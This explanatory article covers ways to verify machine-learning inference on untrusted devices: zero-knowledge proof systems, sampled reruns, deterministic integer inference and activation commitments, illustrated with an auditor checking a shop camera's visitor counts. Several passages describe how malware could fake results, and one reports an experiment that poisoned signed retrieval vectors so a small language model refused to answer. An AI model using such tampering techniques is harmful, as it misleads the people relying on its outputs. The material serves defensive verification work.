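All values are whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p, so fractions have to be scaled up and rounded. In an example from *Bionetta*, a scale of 32 turns 0.2 into 6 and −0.3 into −10. Their product is −60, and dividing by 32² gives −0.059 instead of −0.06. A larger scale makes the error negligible, but each multiplication adds digits, and after a few layers the numbers would wrap around. The circuit (the full set of constraints) therefore has to cut off the extra digits regularly.

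### Setup, prove and verify

A proof system consists of three algorithms:

1. Setup takes the constraints and produces two sets of public parameters, one for proving and one for verifying.
2. Prove takes the proving parameters, the public output y and the private input x, and produces a proof π.
3. Verify takes the verifying parameters, y and π, and accepts or rejects.

Let f be the network and θ its weights. Bionetta proves the relation

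R(θ) = { (y; x) : y ≈ f(x; θ) },

in which y is public, x is private and the sign ≈ allows for rounding. A valid proof shows that the prover knows an input x for which the fixed network f gives the output y. It doesn't reveal anything else about x.

The weights are part of the constraints, so the verifying parameters are specific to one network. If malware makes a proof with M′, that proof fails against the parameters for M. A Bionetta proof is 320 bytes and the verifying parameters are about 3 KB, regardless of the network's size, so the auditor could easily store a month of proofs.

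### Why activations cost more than weights

Most tools treat the weights as values that the prover supplies, so each product of a weight and an input needs its own constraint. A layer with 2,000 inputs and 100 outputs has 200,000 weights, so it needs about 200,000 constraints, or gates in the format that many of these tools use. Bionetta instead builds the weights into the circuit as fixed numbers. Each of the 100 outputs is then a weighted sum of the inputs, which needs no constraint.

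Most of the computation in a proof goes to the activation function, which a network applies after each weighted sum. Without it, several layers in a row would amount to a single weighted sum. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A processor can do this easily, but a list of equations can't directly express "less than zero", so the circuit has to split the number into bits and check the first one.

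In a 4-bit format where a leading 1 marks a negative number, 5 is written as 0101, meaning 0·8 + 1·4 + 0·2 + 1·1, and ReLU leaves it unchanged. A dishonest prover could instead write 5 as 1·8 + 0·4 + 0·2 + (−3)·1, and the leading 1 would make ReLU output 0. To prevent this, the circuit needs the constraint b·(1 − b) = 0 for every bit b, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Bionetta's numbers have 254 bits, so each ReLU needs 254 of these constraints plus one to compute the result, for a total of 25,500 across the layer's 100 outputs.

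Bionetta reduces this with a lookup table. It cuts each number into pieces of 8 bits instead of single bits, and shows that every piece appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255. The layer then needs

2⁹ + (254/8) · 100 = 512 + 3,175 = 3,687

constraints, or about 3,700. The table accounts for 512 of them and the activations for all the rest. This is 54 times fewer than 200,000.

The table check works with fractions. Suppose the pieces are 3, 3 and 5. The prover states how often each table entry occurs, and the circuit checks that

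1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 5) = 2/(X + 3) + 1/(X + 5)

at a random number X. A piece that isn't in the table would add a fraction on the left with no counterpart on the right, and the two sides would almost certainly differ. The prover must not know X before choosing the pieces. Bionetta's prover therefore has to fix the pieces first, and then derives X from a hash of the fixed values.

The number of constraints now depends more on the size of the picture than on the number of weights, because a larger picture produces more intermediate values that each need an activation. A layer with 32 × 32 × 32 outputs takes about 8.36 million constraints without a lookup table. *Bionetta* therefore also proposes networks that apply the activation only in a narrow hidden layer. A layer with 1,000 outputs and 100 hidden values would need a tenth of the activation constraints, but this is a different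 network that has to be trained, and it loses some accuracy.

### Tests on an iPhone

On an iPhone 14 Pro, Bionetta took 13.6 seconds and 700 MB of memory to prove one run of ResNet18, an image classifier. MobileNetV2, a classifier designed for phones, took 23 seconds and 1.7 GB, even though it has less than a third as many weights. The activation function in its standard version caps values at 6 as well as replacing negative values with zero. This takes two comparisons per value instead of the one in ResNet18, which probably explains much of the difference.

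The pictures were tiny, only 28 × 28 pixels for MobileNetV2. The ResNet18 circuit has 12.0 million constraints. At 255 constraints per activation, this implies about 47,000 activations, as many as a standard ResNet18 has for a 32 × 32 picture. For the usual 224 × 224 pixels, it has about 2.3 million activations. If time and memory grew in proportion, one proof would take 11 minutes and 34 GB of memory, more than any phone has. The shop camera crops the picture to the doorway and shrinks it, so 32 × 32 pixels might be enough, but the vendor would have to test whether the classifier can still tell entering from leaving.

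Even so, this is a large improvement. EZKL, a widely used tool that converts ordinary neural networks into proofs, needed about 204 GB of memory and almost four hours for MobileNetV2 in a comparison on a server. Bionetta's developers ran that comparison themselves, and EZKL accepts many more kinds of network. Bionetta also does some of the work earlier, when the network is compiled. According to *Benchmarking Bionetta, the client-side zkML framework*, an earlier post by Rarimo, compiling can take up to 2,000 times longer than with EZKL, but the developer has to do it only once per network.

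At 13.6 seconds per proof, a phone could make about 260 an hour, far fewer than the pictures a visitor counter classifies. A cheap camera might not have the required 700 MB of memory. It could send the picture to a faster computer to make the proof, but that computer would then have access to the picture.

### Public weights and a trusted setup

Bionetta has two requirements that many vendors or auditors will dislike. The first is that the weights must be public. This suits an auditor who wants to inspect the classifier and compile the circuit independently, but not a vendor who considers the model a trade secret.

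Other systems keep the weights hidden with a commitment, a value that fixes hidden data so that the prover can reveal it later but not change it. The vendor publishes a commitment to the weights, and each proof shows that the committed network gave the output. The auditor then knows that the camera's proofs all concern the same network, but not whether that network performs well. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), which examines the assumptions behind cryptographic certificates for models, describes a scheme by Kang and colleagues for testing this. The vendor commits to the model, the customer commits to a set of test examples, and both deposit money. The customer then reveals the examples, and the vendor must prove that the committed model reaches the promised accuracy on them or lose its deposit. Because the vendor commits before seeing the examples, it can't tune the model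 to them.

Bionetta's second requirement is a trusted setup. Groth16, the scheme it builds on, picks secret random numbers α, β, γ, δ and τ, uses them to compute the public parameters, and then has to destroy them. Cryptographers call them toxic waste. In simplified form, a proof consists of three numbers a, b and c that satisfy

a·b = αβ + γu + δc,

where the verifier computes u from the public output. An honest prover sees the secrets only in disguised form, and can satisfy the equation only by combining the public parameters in a way that requires a suitable x. Somebody who kept the secrets can choose a and b at random and compute

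c = (ab − αβ − γu)/δ.

Some proof systems need a setup that generates secret values. Anyone who keeps those values can forge a valid proof of any output without an input picture. If the vendor carries out the setup alone, the auditor has to trust it not to do this.

The remedy is to generate the secrets jointly. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses a scheme whose setup works this way, and explains that nobody can recover the secret as long as one participant is honest. An auditor or landlord who takes part and destroys their own share therefore doesn't have to trust the vendor. But Groth16 needs a new setup for each circuit, and Bionetta's circuit contains the weights, so the participants have to repeat the setup whenever the vendor retrains the classifier.

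### Larger models

ZKTorch can prove inference for a much wider range of networks than Bionetta, including language models, and can keep their weights hidden. Chen and colleagues tested it on a server with 64 threads and 4 TB of memory. Proving inference for ResNet-50 on a full 224 × 224 picture took 6,270 seconds (about 1 hour 45 minutes). The proof was only 85 KB, but checking it took another 63 seconds. Proving a single token from LLaMA-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, took 44 minutes. Proving inference for a network that processes three-dimensional medical scans took six and a half days.

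*zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing system that took 147.7 seconds to prove one run of the language model GPT-2 on 64 tokens. Running the model took 94.55 milliseconds on the same 192-core machine, so the proof took about 1,560 times as long. Adding processor cores hardly helped, because the cores spent their time waiting for data from memory.

zkComposer divides the network into parts and proves each one separately. The prover first commits to the values that pass from one part to the next. Neighbouring proofs use the same commitment, so a dishonest prover can't end one part with one set of values and start the next with another. With 12 parts running side by side, the GPT-2 proof took 30.6 seconds and 211 GB of memory. When the machine worked through the parts one after another, it needed only 31.9 GB but took 288.5 seconds. For VGG16, an image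 classifier, dividing the proof cut the time from 67.0 to 20.6 seconds and raised the memory from 9.6 to 17.1 GB.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also proves a language model's inference layer by layer, and links the layers with a hash chain. It needs no trusted setup. On a single processor with 64 GB of memory, proving one block of a network with a width of 128 took 94.2 seconds, and at a width of 256 the memory ran out. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with a width of 768. For that model, Wang projects about 68 seconds per block on a graphics processor, or roughly 14 minutes in total, but has not measured this.

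| System | Network and input | Proving time | Memory | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bionetta | ResNet18, about 32 × 32 pixels | 13.6 s | 700 MB | iPhone 14 Pro |
| Bionetta | MobileNetV2, 28 × 28 pixels | 23 s | 1.7 GB | iPhone 14 Pro |
| EZKL | MobileNetV2, in Bionetta's comparison | 14,320 s | 204 GB | Server |
| ZKTorch | ResNet-50, 224 × 224 pixels | 6,270 s | 4 TB installed | Server, 64 threads |
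| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B, 1 token | 2,645 s | 4 TB installed | Server, 64 threads |
| zkComposer, parts side by side | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 30.6 s | 211 GB | Server, 192 cores |
| zkComposer, parts in sequence | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 288.5 s | 31.9 GB | Server, 192 cores |
| NanoZK | One block, width 128 | 94.2 s | 64 GB installed | One processor |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because they differ in hardware, privacy and the work they measure. But they show that memory is as much of an obstacle as time. For a language model that is small by current standards, even zkComposer's slower version needs more memory than the largest phones have.

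Proofs on phones are improving, though mostly for simpler statements than "this network gave this output". The Block (2026) reports that ProveKit, a toolkit from the identity project World, produces a proof in seconds on an ordinary phone and in less than half a minute on a cheap one. These proofs establish facts about a person, such as that they hold a valid driver's licence. *GPU-Accelerated WHIR Proving on Apple Silicon* describes moving another general proof system to the graphics processor, which made it about 1.4 to 2.3 times faster on an iPhone's A19 chip. World's Mobile IrisCode project is closer to the shop camera example. According to an audit by the security company Least Authority, it applies proofs of machine learning to biometric checks on the user's own phone. For ordinary image classifiers, Bionetta's tests remain the best guide to what a phone can do.

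### Why a compromised operating system can't fake the proof

Every earlier method depends on something in the device that the attacker can't change, such as a key, a monitor circuit or a clock speed. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on any such component. Its definition of security treats the prover as an attacker who can rewrite every program on the device, including the proving software.

The definition, called knowledge soundness, covers any prover that runs in a feasible amount of time and gets its proofs accepted. For each such prover, there must be a second algorithm, the extractor, that can obtain a valid x from the prover's computation, except with negligible probability. This means nobody can make an acceptable proof without having an input that really gives the stated output. If malware changes a weight, stops the network halfway or edits a score, or if the processor has a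 fault, at least one constraint no longer holds and the proof fails.

For the same reason, the proof also holds against a shopkeeper who opens the chip and reads all its keys, an attack that defeats VAPE and VECODI. It also holds against the vendor if the vendor doesn't know the secrets from the setup. Malware can still prevent the camera from producing a proof, so the auditor has to treat a missing proof as a failure.

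The guarantee holds only if the circuit is correct. If a programmer forgot the constraint b·(1 − b) = 0, malware could turn a positive number into zero, as in the 4-bit example, and the verifier would accept the result. If the weights are public, the auditor can compile the circuit independently, but the compiler might contain the mistake. Developers therefore commission audits of their proof software. Least Authority completed a second audit for Mobile IrisCode in March 2025, and one of a proof toolkit for mobile devices in May 2026. The guarantee also depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently on an ordinary computer. Wang notes that a quantum computer could solve the one NanoZK uses, the discrete logarithm.

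### Which picture?

The statement "the prover knows a picture that M classifies as 'nobody'" is almost useless on its own, because everyone already believes that such pictures exist. Malware could keep one photograph of an empty doorway and use it repeatedly to prove "nobody".

The statement becomes useful when it refers to a particular picture. Suppose the camera commits to each picture x by hashing it together with a random number r, and puts the result c in its signed log. The relation then becomes

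R(θ) = { (y, c; x, r) : y ≈ f(x; θ) and c = H(x, r) }.

The auditor can later choose records at random and request proofs for only those. If malware committed to the real picture of the woman walking in, it can't prove that M outputs "nobody" for that picture. The camera would have to keep its small pictures until the audit, but a greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels takes only 784 bytes. Wang recommends NanoZK for this sort of auditing, whether of a sample or of a log after the fact.

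Malware can still commit to the photograph of the empty doorway from the start. As with signed logs, the auditor needs separate evidence that the picture came from the sensor. A nonce would show that the proof is recent, but the picture could still be old.

A sensor that signed its own pictures would close this gap, except that someone could still tape a photograph over the lens. The circuit would then have to check the picture's hash. According to Wang, SHA-256 takes about 25,000 constraints inside a circuit, and it processes its input in blocks of 64 bytes. If each block needs that many, a picture of 28 × 28 pixels needs about 325,000 constraints, which is acceptable next to ResNet18's 12 million. But a sensor would normally sign the full picture before the camera crops and shrinks it. At that rate, hashing two million greyscale pixels would take about 780 million constraints. The sensor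 would have to use a hash function designed for such circuits, or shrink the picture before signing it.

### Which result did the camera use?

The camera can prove that M classified a picture as "somebody entering" and still leave the counter unchanged. If the same network controlled a door lock, malware could produce a valid proof that the network's output was "unknown person" and open the door anyway. The proof covers only the network's output and doesn't constrain what other software does with it.

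If the device reports a count, the vendor can include the counting in the circuit, since additions add no work to the proof. The auditor would receive a proof that a list of committed pictures contains 48 people entering. Malware could still leave pictures off the list. A fixed schedule, such as one picture per second, would make gaps visible, but an hour would contain 3,600 pictures, and the phone can prove inference on only about 260 of them. The auditor is therefore limited to samples, or to a much smaller network.

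### Is the proved network the deployed one?

The circuit uses scaled whole numbers, while the camera's ordinary software might use floating-point numbers or 8-bit whole numbers. The two versions have the same weights but can give slightly different scores. This usually doesn't matter, but if "somebody entering" scores 0.501 and "nobody" 0.499, a small difference can reverse the result. A camera running the unmodified network might then report a class that it can't prove.

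Chen and colleagues found that the original ResNet-50 classified 76.46% of the test pictures correctly, and the version in the circuit 76.04%. At least 42 pictures in every 10,000 must therefore have received a different class. The true number may be higher, because some pictures could have changed from wrong to right and cancelled out others. In its benchmark post, Rarimo criticises a competing system, deep-prove, for rounding to 8 bits, and says that deep-prove's outputs rarely match those of the original model. But if the camera's NPU also uses 8-bit numbers, the best match is a circuit that rounds in exactly the same way as the NPU, rather than a more precise one.

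The vendor could avoid the problem by making the circuit's output the official one. The counter would then use the proved class, and the fast result from the NPU would be only a preview. A camera that proves only a sample of its inferences can't do this, so the auditor and the vendor have to agree beforehand how many mismatches are acceptable.

### A function's value and a physical run

The proof contains no evidence about the NPU. To make it, the software has to calculate every intermediate value in arithmetic that wraps around at p, which ordinary NPUs aren't built for, so it evaluates the network a second time, usually on the main processor. The NPU could have been switched off, or running M′ for the live count while the main processor produced valid proofs for M.

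The proof doesn't show that the camera did the work, because a laptop with the same picture could have made it. This is the main difference from a proof of execution such as VAPE's, which shows that a particular device ran a program but depends on that device's hardware.

| | Proof of execution (VAPE) | Zero-knowledge proof (Bionetta) |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | This device ran program F to the end and got y | The prover knows an x for which network f gives y |
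| What the auditor trusts | The monitor circuit and the key | The mathematics, the constraints and the setup |
| If the owner extracts the device's keys | The owner can forge it | It still holds |
| Could another computer have made it? | No | Yes |
| Can it cover the sensor? | Yes, if F reads the sensor | Only if something else vouches for the picture |
| Main limit | Memory of a tiny processor, and no NPU | Proving time and memory |

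Whether the difference matters depends on what the auditor wants to know. The landlord wants an accurate visitor count and doesn't care which chip calculated it, so a proof about the right picture is better evidence than a record of which program ran. A safety inspector who wants to know what the NPU did just before an accident would learn nothing from that proof.

The two methods could also be combined. VAPE has too little memory for most classifiers, but it could protect a tiny program that reads a small picture from the sensor, commits to it and outputs only the commitment. A more powerful processor in the same camera could then take as long as it needed to prove what M outputs for the committed picture. Malware on that processor could not replace the picture or misreport the class. None of the systems described here does this, and the camera would still need VAPE's monitor, and therefore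 a new chip.

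## Can an auditor check a result by running the model again?

If the auditor is allowed to see some of the pictures, they can run M on those pictures and compare the answers with the camera's record. This is simpler than a zero-knowledge proof, and the camera only has to keep the pictures and commit to them. But every picture the auditor checks has to leave the camera, which the vendor promised would never happen, so the auditor should check only a small random sample.

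### Commit, draw, reveal, recompute

The check has four steps:

1. The camera commits to each picture and its class, and sends the auditor one signed hash that covers all the records so far, using a hash chain or a tree of hashes.
2. The auditor draws k record numbers at random.
3. The camera reveals those pictures, along with the random values it mixed into their commitments.
4. The auditor checks that each picture fits its commitment, runs M on it, and compares the result with the recorded class.

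A missing picture counts as a failure, just as a missing proof does.

Having the camera commit to its pictures before the auditor chooses which ones to check prevents two kinds of cheating. If the auditor named the pictures first, malware could run the original model M on those and the modified model M′ on all the others. If the camera revealed pictures it had never committed to, malware could support a false result of "nobody" with any photograph of an empty doorway.

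The camera must not influence the draw either. Suppose it used a hash of its own records to select which ones to check, and each draw had a 5% chance of missing every false record. Malware could change a random value in one record and recompute the hash until the draw missed them all, which would take about 20 attempts on average. *SciCheck* (2026), which checks claims about how a neural network was trained, therefore selects its samples using randomness that becomes available only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. In the shop, this would also show the landlord that the auditor did not choose the pictures to favour the vendor.

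The scheme in *SciCheck* also limits how much data the machine has to store. The person training the network commits at the end of each stage, keeps the parts that the draw selects and deletes the rest. A camera that takes one picture per second could do this every hour. At 784 bytes per picture, it would need to hold at most about 2.8 MB of pictures, plus those kept from earlier draws.

Researchers have used random checks on untrusted machines before. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues test random blocks of a client's files, instead of downloading everything, to confirm that a server still has them.

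### How many pictures are enough?

Let p be the share of records that are false. One random record is correct with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all miss the false ones with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The auditor therefore finds at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If 1% of the records are false and the auditor checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The total number of records hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a year of records as for a day of them.

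But p may be much smaller than the error in the count suggests. Suppose the camera takes 3,600 pictures in an hour, and 48 people enter, each appearing in one picture. Malware that drops every tenth visitor lowers the count by 10% but falsifies only about five pictures, or 0.13%.

| Share of false records | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
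| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.13% (every tenth visitor) | 33% | About 2,250 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

For a small p, the last column is roughly 3/p. Even if M took a second per picture, the auditor could check 2,250 pictures in under 40 minutes. The larger drawback is that 2,250 pictures leave the camera, about eight an hour over a month of ten-hour days.

Sampling can also deter cheating that it would not reliably catch. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained partly on computers that its developers don't control. The computers' operators are rewarded for valid results and penalised for invalid ones. They don't know which results the developers will check, so they have a reason to compute all of them honestly. Such checks deter a vendor that would lose its contract if caught, but not a malware author who has nothing to lose.

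### Why honest reruns differ

Two runs of the same unmodified network on the same picture can give slightly different scores, so an auditor's rerun may not match the original result exactly.

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The result of an addition then depends on the order. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an example with three numbers:

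(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the format has too few digits to represent 10²⁰ + 0.1, so the 0.1 disappears. In another test, adding the same eight numbers in random orders gave 102 different results. A neural network adds up thousands of products for each intermediate value, so small differences can arise throughout the computation.

Running a model again on the same input can give different results if the software chooses a different kernel, the small program that performs an operation such as a matrix multiplication, because this changes the order of the calculations. Kernels often divide the work differently depending on the batch size, which is the number of inputs the processor handles at once. On a busy server, the batch size depends on how many other people are using it. A different chip or software version can also change the results. Thinking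 Machines disputes the common explanation that results vary because a graphics processor's cores finish in an unpredictable order, since multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on the same processor gave identical bits every time.

The shop camera processes one picture at a time, so its batch size is constant, but the auditor's computer probably has a different chip. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a small network with the same software on an ordinary x86 processor and on the Arm processor of a Raspberry Pi. The outputs differed by up to 0.00000019, which is far too small to matter for most purposes but enough to change a SHA-256 hash completely.

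Many small devices use 8-bit whole numbers (INT8), which doesn't guarantee identical results either. Some software scales the numbers to fit the largest value in the batch, so one input can affect the rounding of another. In the same tests, this changed outputs by up to 0.03.

The auditor's simplest option is to buy an identical camera and run the same software on it. This probably works if the classifier runs on the main processor. It is less certain for a neural processing unit (NPU), because the vendor's compiler decides how to arrange the calculation, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis leave such chips to future work.

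### tritify: the same bits on every machine

Whole numbers don't have this problem, since adding them in any order gives the same sum. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) describes tritify, software that runs a neural network entirely with whole numbers so that repeated runs produce exactly the same bits. It converts the weights once, to a grid with 265,720 steps on each side of zero. It uses lookup tables in place of functions such as exponentials, which different computers round differently. It also fixes the size of every number and the rounding rule.

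Karim tested the approach on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. For an input of 512 tokens, an Apple computer with an Arm processor and an AMD server with an x86 processor produced outputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor could therefore compare two hashes instead of deciding how much difference between outputs to allow.

The whole-number version only approximates the original floating-point model. The two chose the same next token at 509 of the 512 positions, and at the other three, the two best candidates had almost the same score. If no score is off by more than ε, the choice can change only when the best two are within 2ε of each other. The largest error in this test was 0.21, so a lead of more than 0.42 guaranteed the same choice. For an image model that outlines objects, the two versions matched on all 65,536 pixels of the chosen outline.

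Processing the 512 tokens took tritify 133.7 seconds on a single thread without vector instructions and 11.4 seconds with vector instructions and several threads, and the hash stayed the same. This 11.8-fold speedup is relative to tritify's own slowest version, and Karim does not claim that tritify is faster than ordinary floating-point software. Because tritify multiplies 32-bit numbers and adds the results in 64 bits, it would be a poor fit for an NPU built for 8-bit arithmetic. Its tests on a graphics processor cover one matrix multiplication, not a whole model.

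tritify does scale intermediate values by their largest element, so its output still depends on how the software groups the inputs. When it processed a text token by token instead of all at once, the bits changed, though every choice of token stayed the same. The auditor would have to process the pictures in the same groups as the camera, which is easy if both handle one at a time.

The larger experiments show that the result doesn't depend on which machine does the work. Karim divided a model of 106 billion parameters among three computers, and its answer and every layer's hash matched those from a single machine. But all the machines were honest. Guaranteeing the result against a dishonest machine is future work, because it would need a rule for choosing samples, a way to bind the intermediate results and a stated model of the attacker. The commit-and-draw procedure supplies the sampling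 rule for whole pictures, and an auditor who runs the classifier from start to finish doesn't need the intermediate results to be bound.

### What a tolerance gives away

An auditor who can't reproduce a result bit for bit has to accept small differences, which an attacker can exploit. *Signed but Steerable* measures how much freedom this tolerance gives the attacker. The paper studies retrieval vectors, but the same reasoning applies to a classifier's output.

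A device that answers questions offline may store text passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same with the user's question. The device finds the passages whose vectors are at the smallest angle to the question's vector and gives them to a language model. Computing vectors is slow on small devices, so publishers often ship them with the text and sign both. The signature shows who published the vectors, but not that they match the text.

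The device can recompute a vector and accept the shipped one if the angle between them is at most α. Let θ_g be the angle between the question and the right passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the closest wrong one. Their difference, m = θ_c − θ_g, is the margin. The attacker can turn the wrong passage's vector towards the question by α and still pass the check. It then ranks first if θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as

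m < α.

The share of questions an attacker can hijack equals the share whose margin is smaller than the tolerance, a result Feretzakis and Papaspyridis call the margin law. If the right passage is at 50° and the closest wrong one at 55°, the margin is 5°, so a tolerance of 2.6° is safe and one of 8.1° is not. The operator can calculate this share from honest vectors and a list of typical questions, without attempting an attack.

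The table shows results for two embedding models on a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia articles. It includes only questions for which the right passage ranks first when nobody has tampered with the vectors.

| Tolerance | Angle | Exposed with BGE-M3 | Exposed with MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point differences between x86 and Arm | 0.04° | 0.49% | 0.24% |
| Cosine of at least 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
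| Cosine of at least 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| Set to accept honest INT8 vectors | 25.3° | 100% | 98.4% |

Across five text collections, up to 5.5% of questions were exposed at the floating-point tolerance. Most of these cases were harmless because the "wrong" passage was an exact copy of the right one. Excluding such copies, the figure was at most 1.2%. At the INT8 tolerance, which accepts 99.9% of honest MiniLM vectors, 98–100% of questions were exposed.

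Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also attacked a Raspberry Pi 5 running a small language model. They added a note stating that the collection did not contain the requested information, and gave it a vector that brought it into the search results. With the INT8 tolerance, the share of correct answers to 100 questions fell from 0.75 to 0.39, mostly because the model refused to answer. With a tolerance of 0.999, the share was 0.74. Bringing one unrelated note into the results takes a much larger rotation than promoting the closest wrong passage.

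### Comparing codes instead of numbers

Vector databases usually save space by rounding each number in a vector to one of a small set of levels, for instance 256, and storing only the level, called a code. In the proposed solution, the verifier recomputes the vector from the text, rounds it the same way, and checks that its codes exactly match the stored ones.

Floating-point noise rarely changes a code, but it can near a rounding boundary. On a grid of whole numbers, 7.4999999 rounds to 7 and 7.5000001 rounds to 8. The verifier therefore marks a code as ambiguous if its own value lies within a narrow guard band around a boundary, and accepts either neighbouring code there. Everywhere else, it requires an exact match. It then replaces the accepted codes with its own, so the publisher can't gain anything by choosing between neighbours.

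This check accepted every honest vector in samples from three platforms when it used suitable guard bands. Without a guard band, it rejected 0.6% to 9% of honest vectors in the 8-bit format. The right guard band width depends on the machines and the model, so the operator has to measure it for each combination.

Recomputing the vectors takes most of the computing time. Checking eight passages per second on the Raspberry Pi made its language model write 23–31% more slowly, because both programs shared the processor. Recomputing the vectors for all 1,745 passages took only 73 seconds, so the device could do this while idle.

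The same approach suits the shop camera. If the auditor accepted any score within ε of their own, malware could change the class whenever the top two scores were less than 2ε apart, by lowering the winning score by ε and raising the runner-up by ε. The auditor should compare the classes instead, and accept a different class only if the two are almost tied in the auditor's own run. Malware could still choose "nobody" in every close case, so the auditor should record how these cases were decided and investigate if nearly all of them lowered the camera's count.

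### CheckNet's secret outputs

Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung (2019) made an early attempt to check inference without rerunning the model. Their method, CheckNet, combines two tests, and they describe it as "like a checksum for neural network inference".

To detect altered outputs, the model's owner expands the output layer, for example from 10 values to 100, and retrains it so that each of 30 secret groups of values gives the full classification. An attacker who changes some values without knowing the groups will probably make the groups disagree. To detect reused outputs, a small extra network predicts a 64-bit code for the output directly from the input. If the device returns an old result for a different picture, the code usually won't match it.

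Comiter and colleagues report the results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest result. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On two image classifiers, the AUC was 0.95 and 0.97 for changed classes, but 0.88 and 0.87 for replayed results, which only the second test can detect.

CheckNet in its current form would not work for the shop camera. Information about which outputs mean "somebody entering" must stay off the device, so the device can't count visitors itself. If the vendor is the suspect, the auditor would also have to retrain the output layer and keep the groups secret from the vendor.

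### Committing to the values inside the network

Comparing classes can miss a substituted model. If M′ disagrees with M on only one picture in a thousand, rerunning M gives the same class for the other 999, even though M′ produced every result. The two networks' activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer to the next, usually differ much more often. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 therefore make the device commit to its activations as well.

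*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check a language model's output by running the model again. For every 32 tokens, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. It stores them as a polynomial in 258 bytes, compared with 262 KB for the full activations. The verifier reruns the model and checks that the values are close enough. Large activations suit this check because rounding affects them less. In one test with 2,000 requests, the floating-point exponent matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, but for only 91.5% of all 4,096. The verifier can process the finished text all at once instead of token by token, which makes checking up to 100 times faster than generating, according to *INTELLECT-2*.

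Ong and colleagues detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, and rejected no honest run. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, object that TOPLOC's fixed threshold misses smaller changes, such as some forms of quantization. Their own activation check, which compresses the values with a random projection, detected a model with 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC above 0.999. *VeriLLM* (2025) objects instead that TOPLOC needs a trusted party to rerun the model, a role the auditor already has in the shop.

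*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in the network and uses commitments to settle disputes. The provider commits to the input, the output and the model. If a challenger reruns the model and gets a result outside the tolerance, the provider divides the network into parts and commits to the values that pass between them. The challenger names the first part whose output is wrong, and the provider divides that part again. With 1,000 operations and ten parts per round, three rounds isolate a single operation, which a third party can check with little computation.

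The tolerance comes from the theory of rounding errors or from measurements on several graphics processors. For language models and similar networks, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones. Attacks designed to stay within the tolerance succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts against theoretical tolerances and never against measured ones. Recording the necessary data increased the running time of a language model with eight billion parameters by 0.3%.

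Both methods require somebody to rerun the whole model. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid this by checking one random path through the network:

1. The device puts all activations into a tree of hashes and sends the verifier the top hash and the output.
2. The verifier picks one output value at random.
3. The device reveals that value, the values it depends on in the previous layer, and the weights that connect them.
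4. The verifier recalculates the value, then picks one of the values it depends on and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

This avoids the problem of unstable hashes because the verifier doesn't have to reproduce the device's hash. The verifier uses the hash only to confirm which numbers the device committed to, and can then allow for rounding when recalculating them. *TensorCommitments* (2026) uses a different kind of tree and also lets a verifier query selected layers against one short commitment.

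Anchuri and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 classifier to distinguish dogs from cats and another to distinguish dogs from squirrels, then showed both images of dogs. Both classifiers can correctly answer "dog", but the activations of the second did not fit the weights of the first on any of 176,100 random paths. For a language model with seven billion parameters, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, while a zero-knowledge proof took 388 seconds to make. The path check's proof is larger than the zero-knowledge proof, at 3.4 MB compared with 183 KB, and it reveals some of the activations and weights.

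The method is much weaker against an attacker who forges the activations. If malware changes one value in a layer of N values and calculates everything after it correctly, checking one random path detects the change with a probability of 1/N. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that two-class classifiers are safe because an attacker can only flip the answer, which doesn't seem to follow. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 reads 512 values, and malware could flip the answer by making one of them large enough. Checking one path would detect this with a probability of 1/512, and checking 300 paths with a probability of about 44%.

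For the shop camera, a full rerun is better because it finds such a change every time and the classifier is small. Path checks are meant for models that the verifier can't run. Committing to activations can still help if the vendor has secretly installed a classifier that needs less compute, since the first picture the auditor checks will probably reveal it. Malware designed to lower the count can avoid this by running M on every picture, recording the real activations, and falsifying only the records of the visitors it drops. The share of suspicious records then returns to 0.13%.

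### What a match shows

When a rerun matches, the auditor knows that M gives the recorded class for the recorded picture and that the camera had fixed both before the auditor drew the sample. If 300 random records all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all records are wrong. The camera can also reveal the classes of all its records without revealing the pictures, so the auditor can add them up and compare the total with the reported count.

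A single mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because the camera may have been running last week's version of the classifier, or a memory fault may have changed a weight. But the auditor has the picture and the signed record, so they can investigate the cause.

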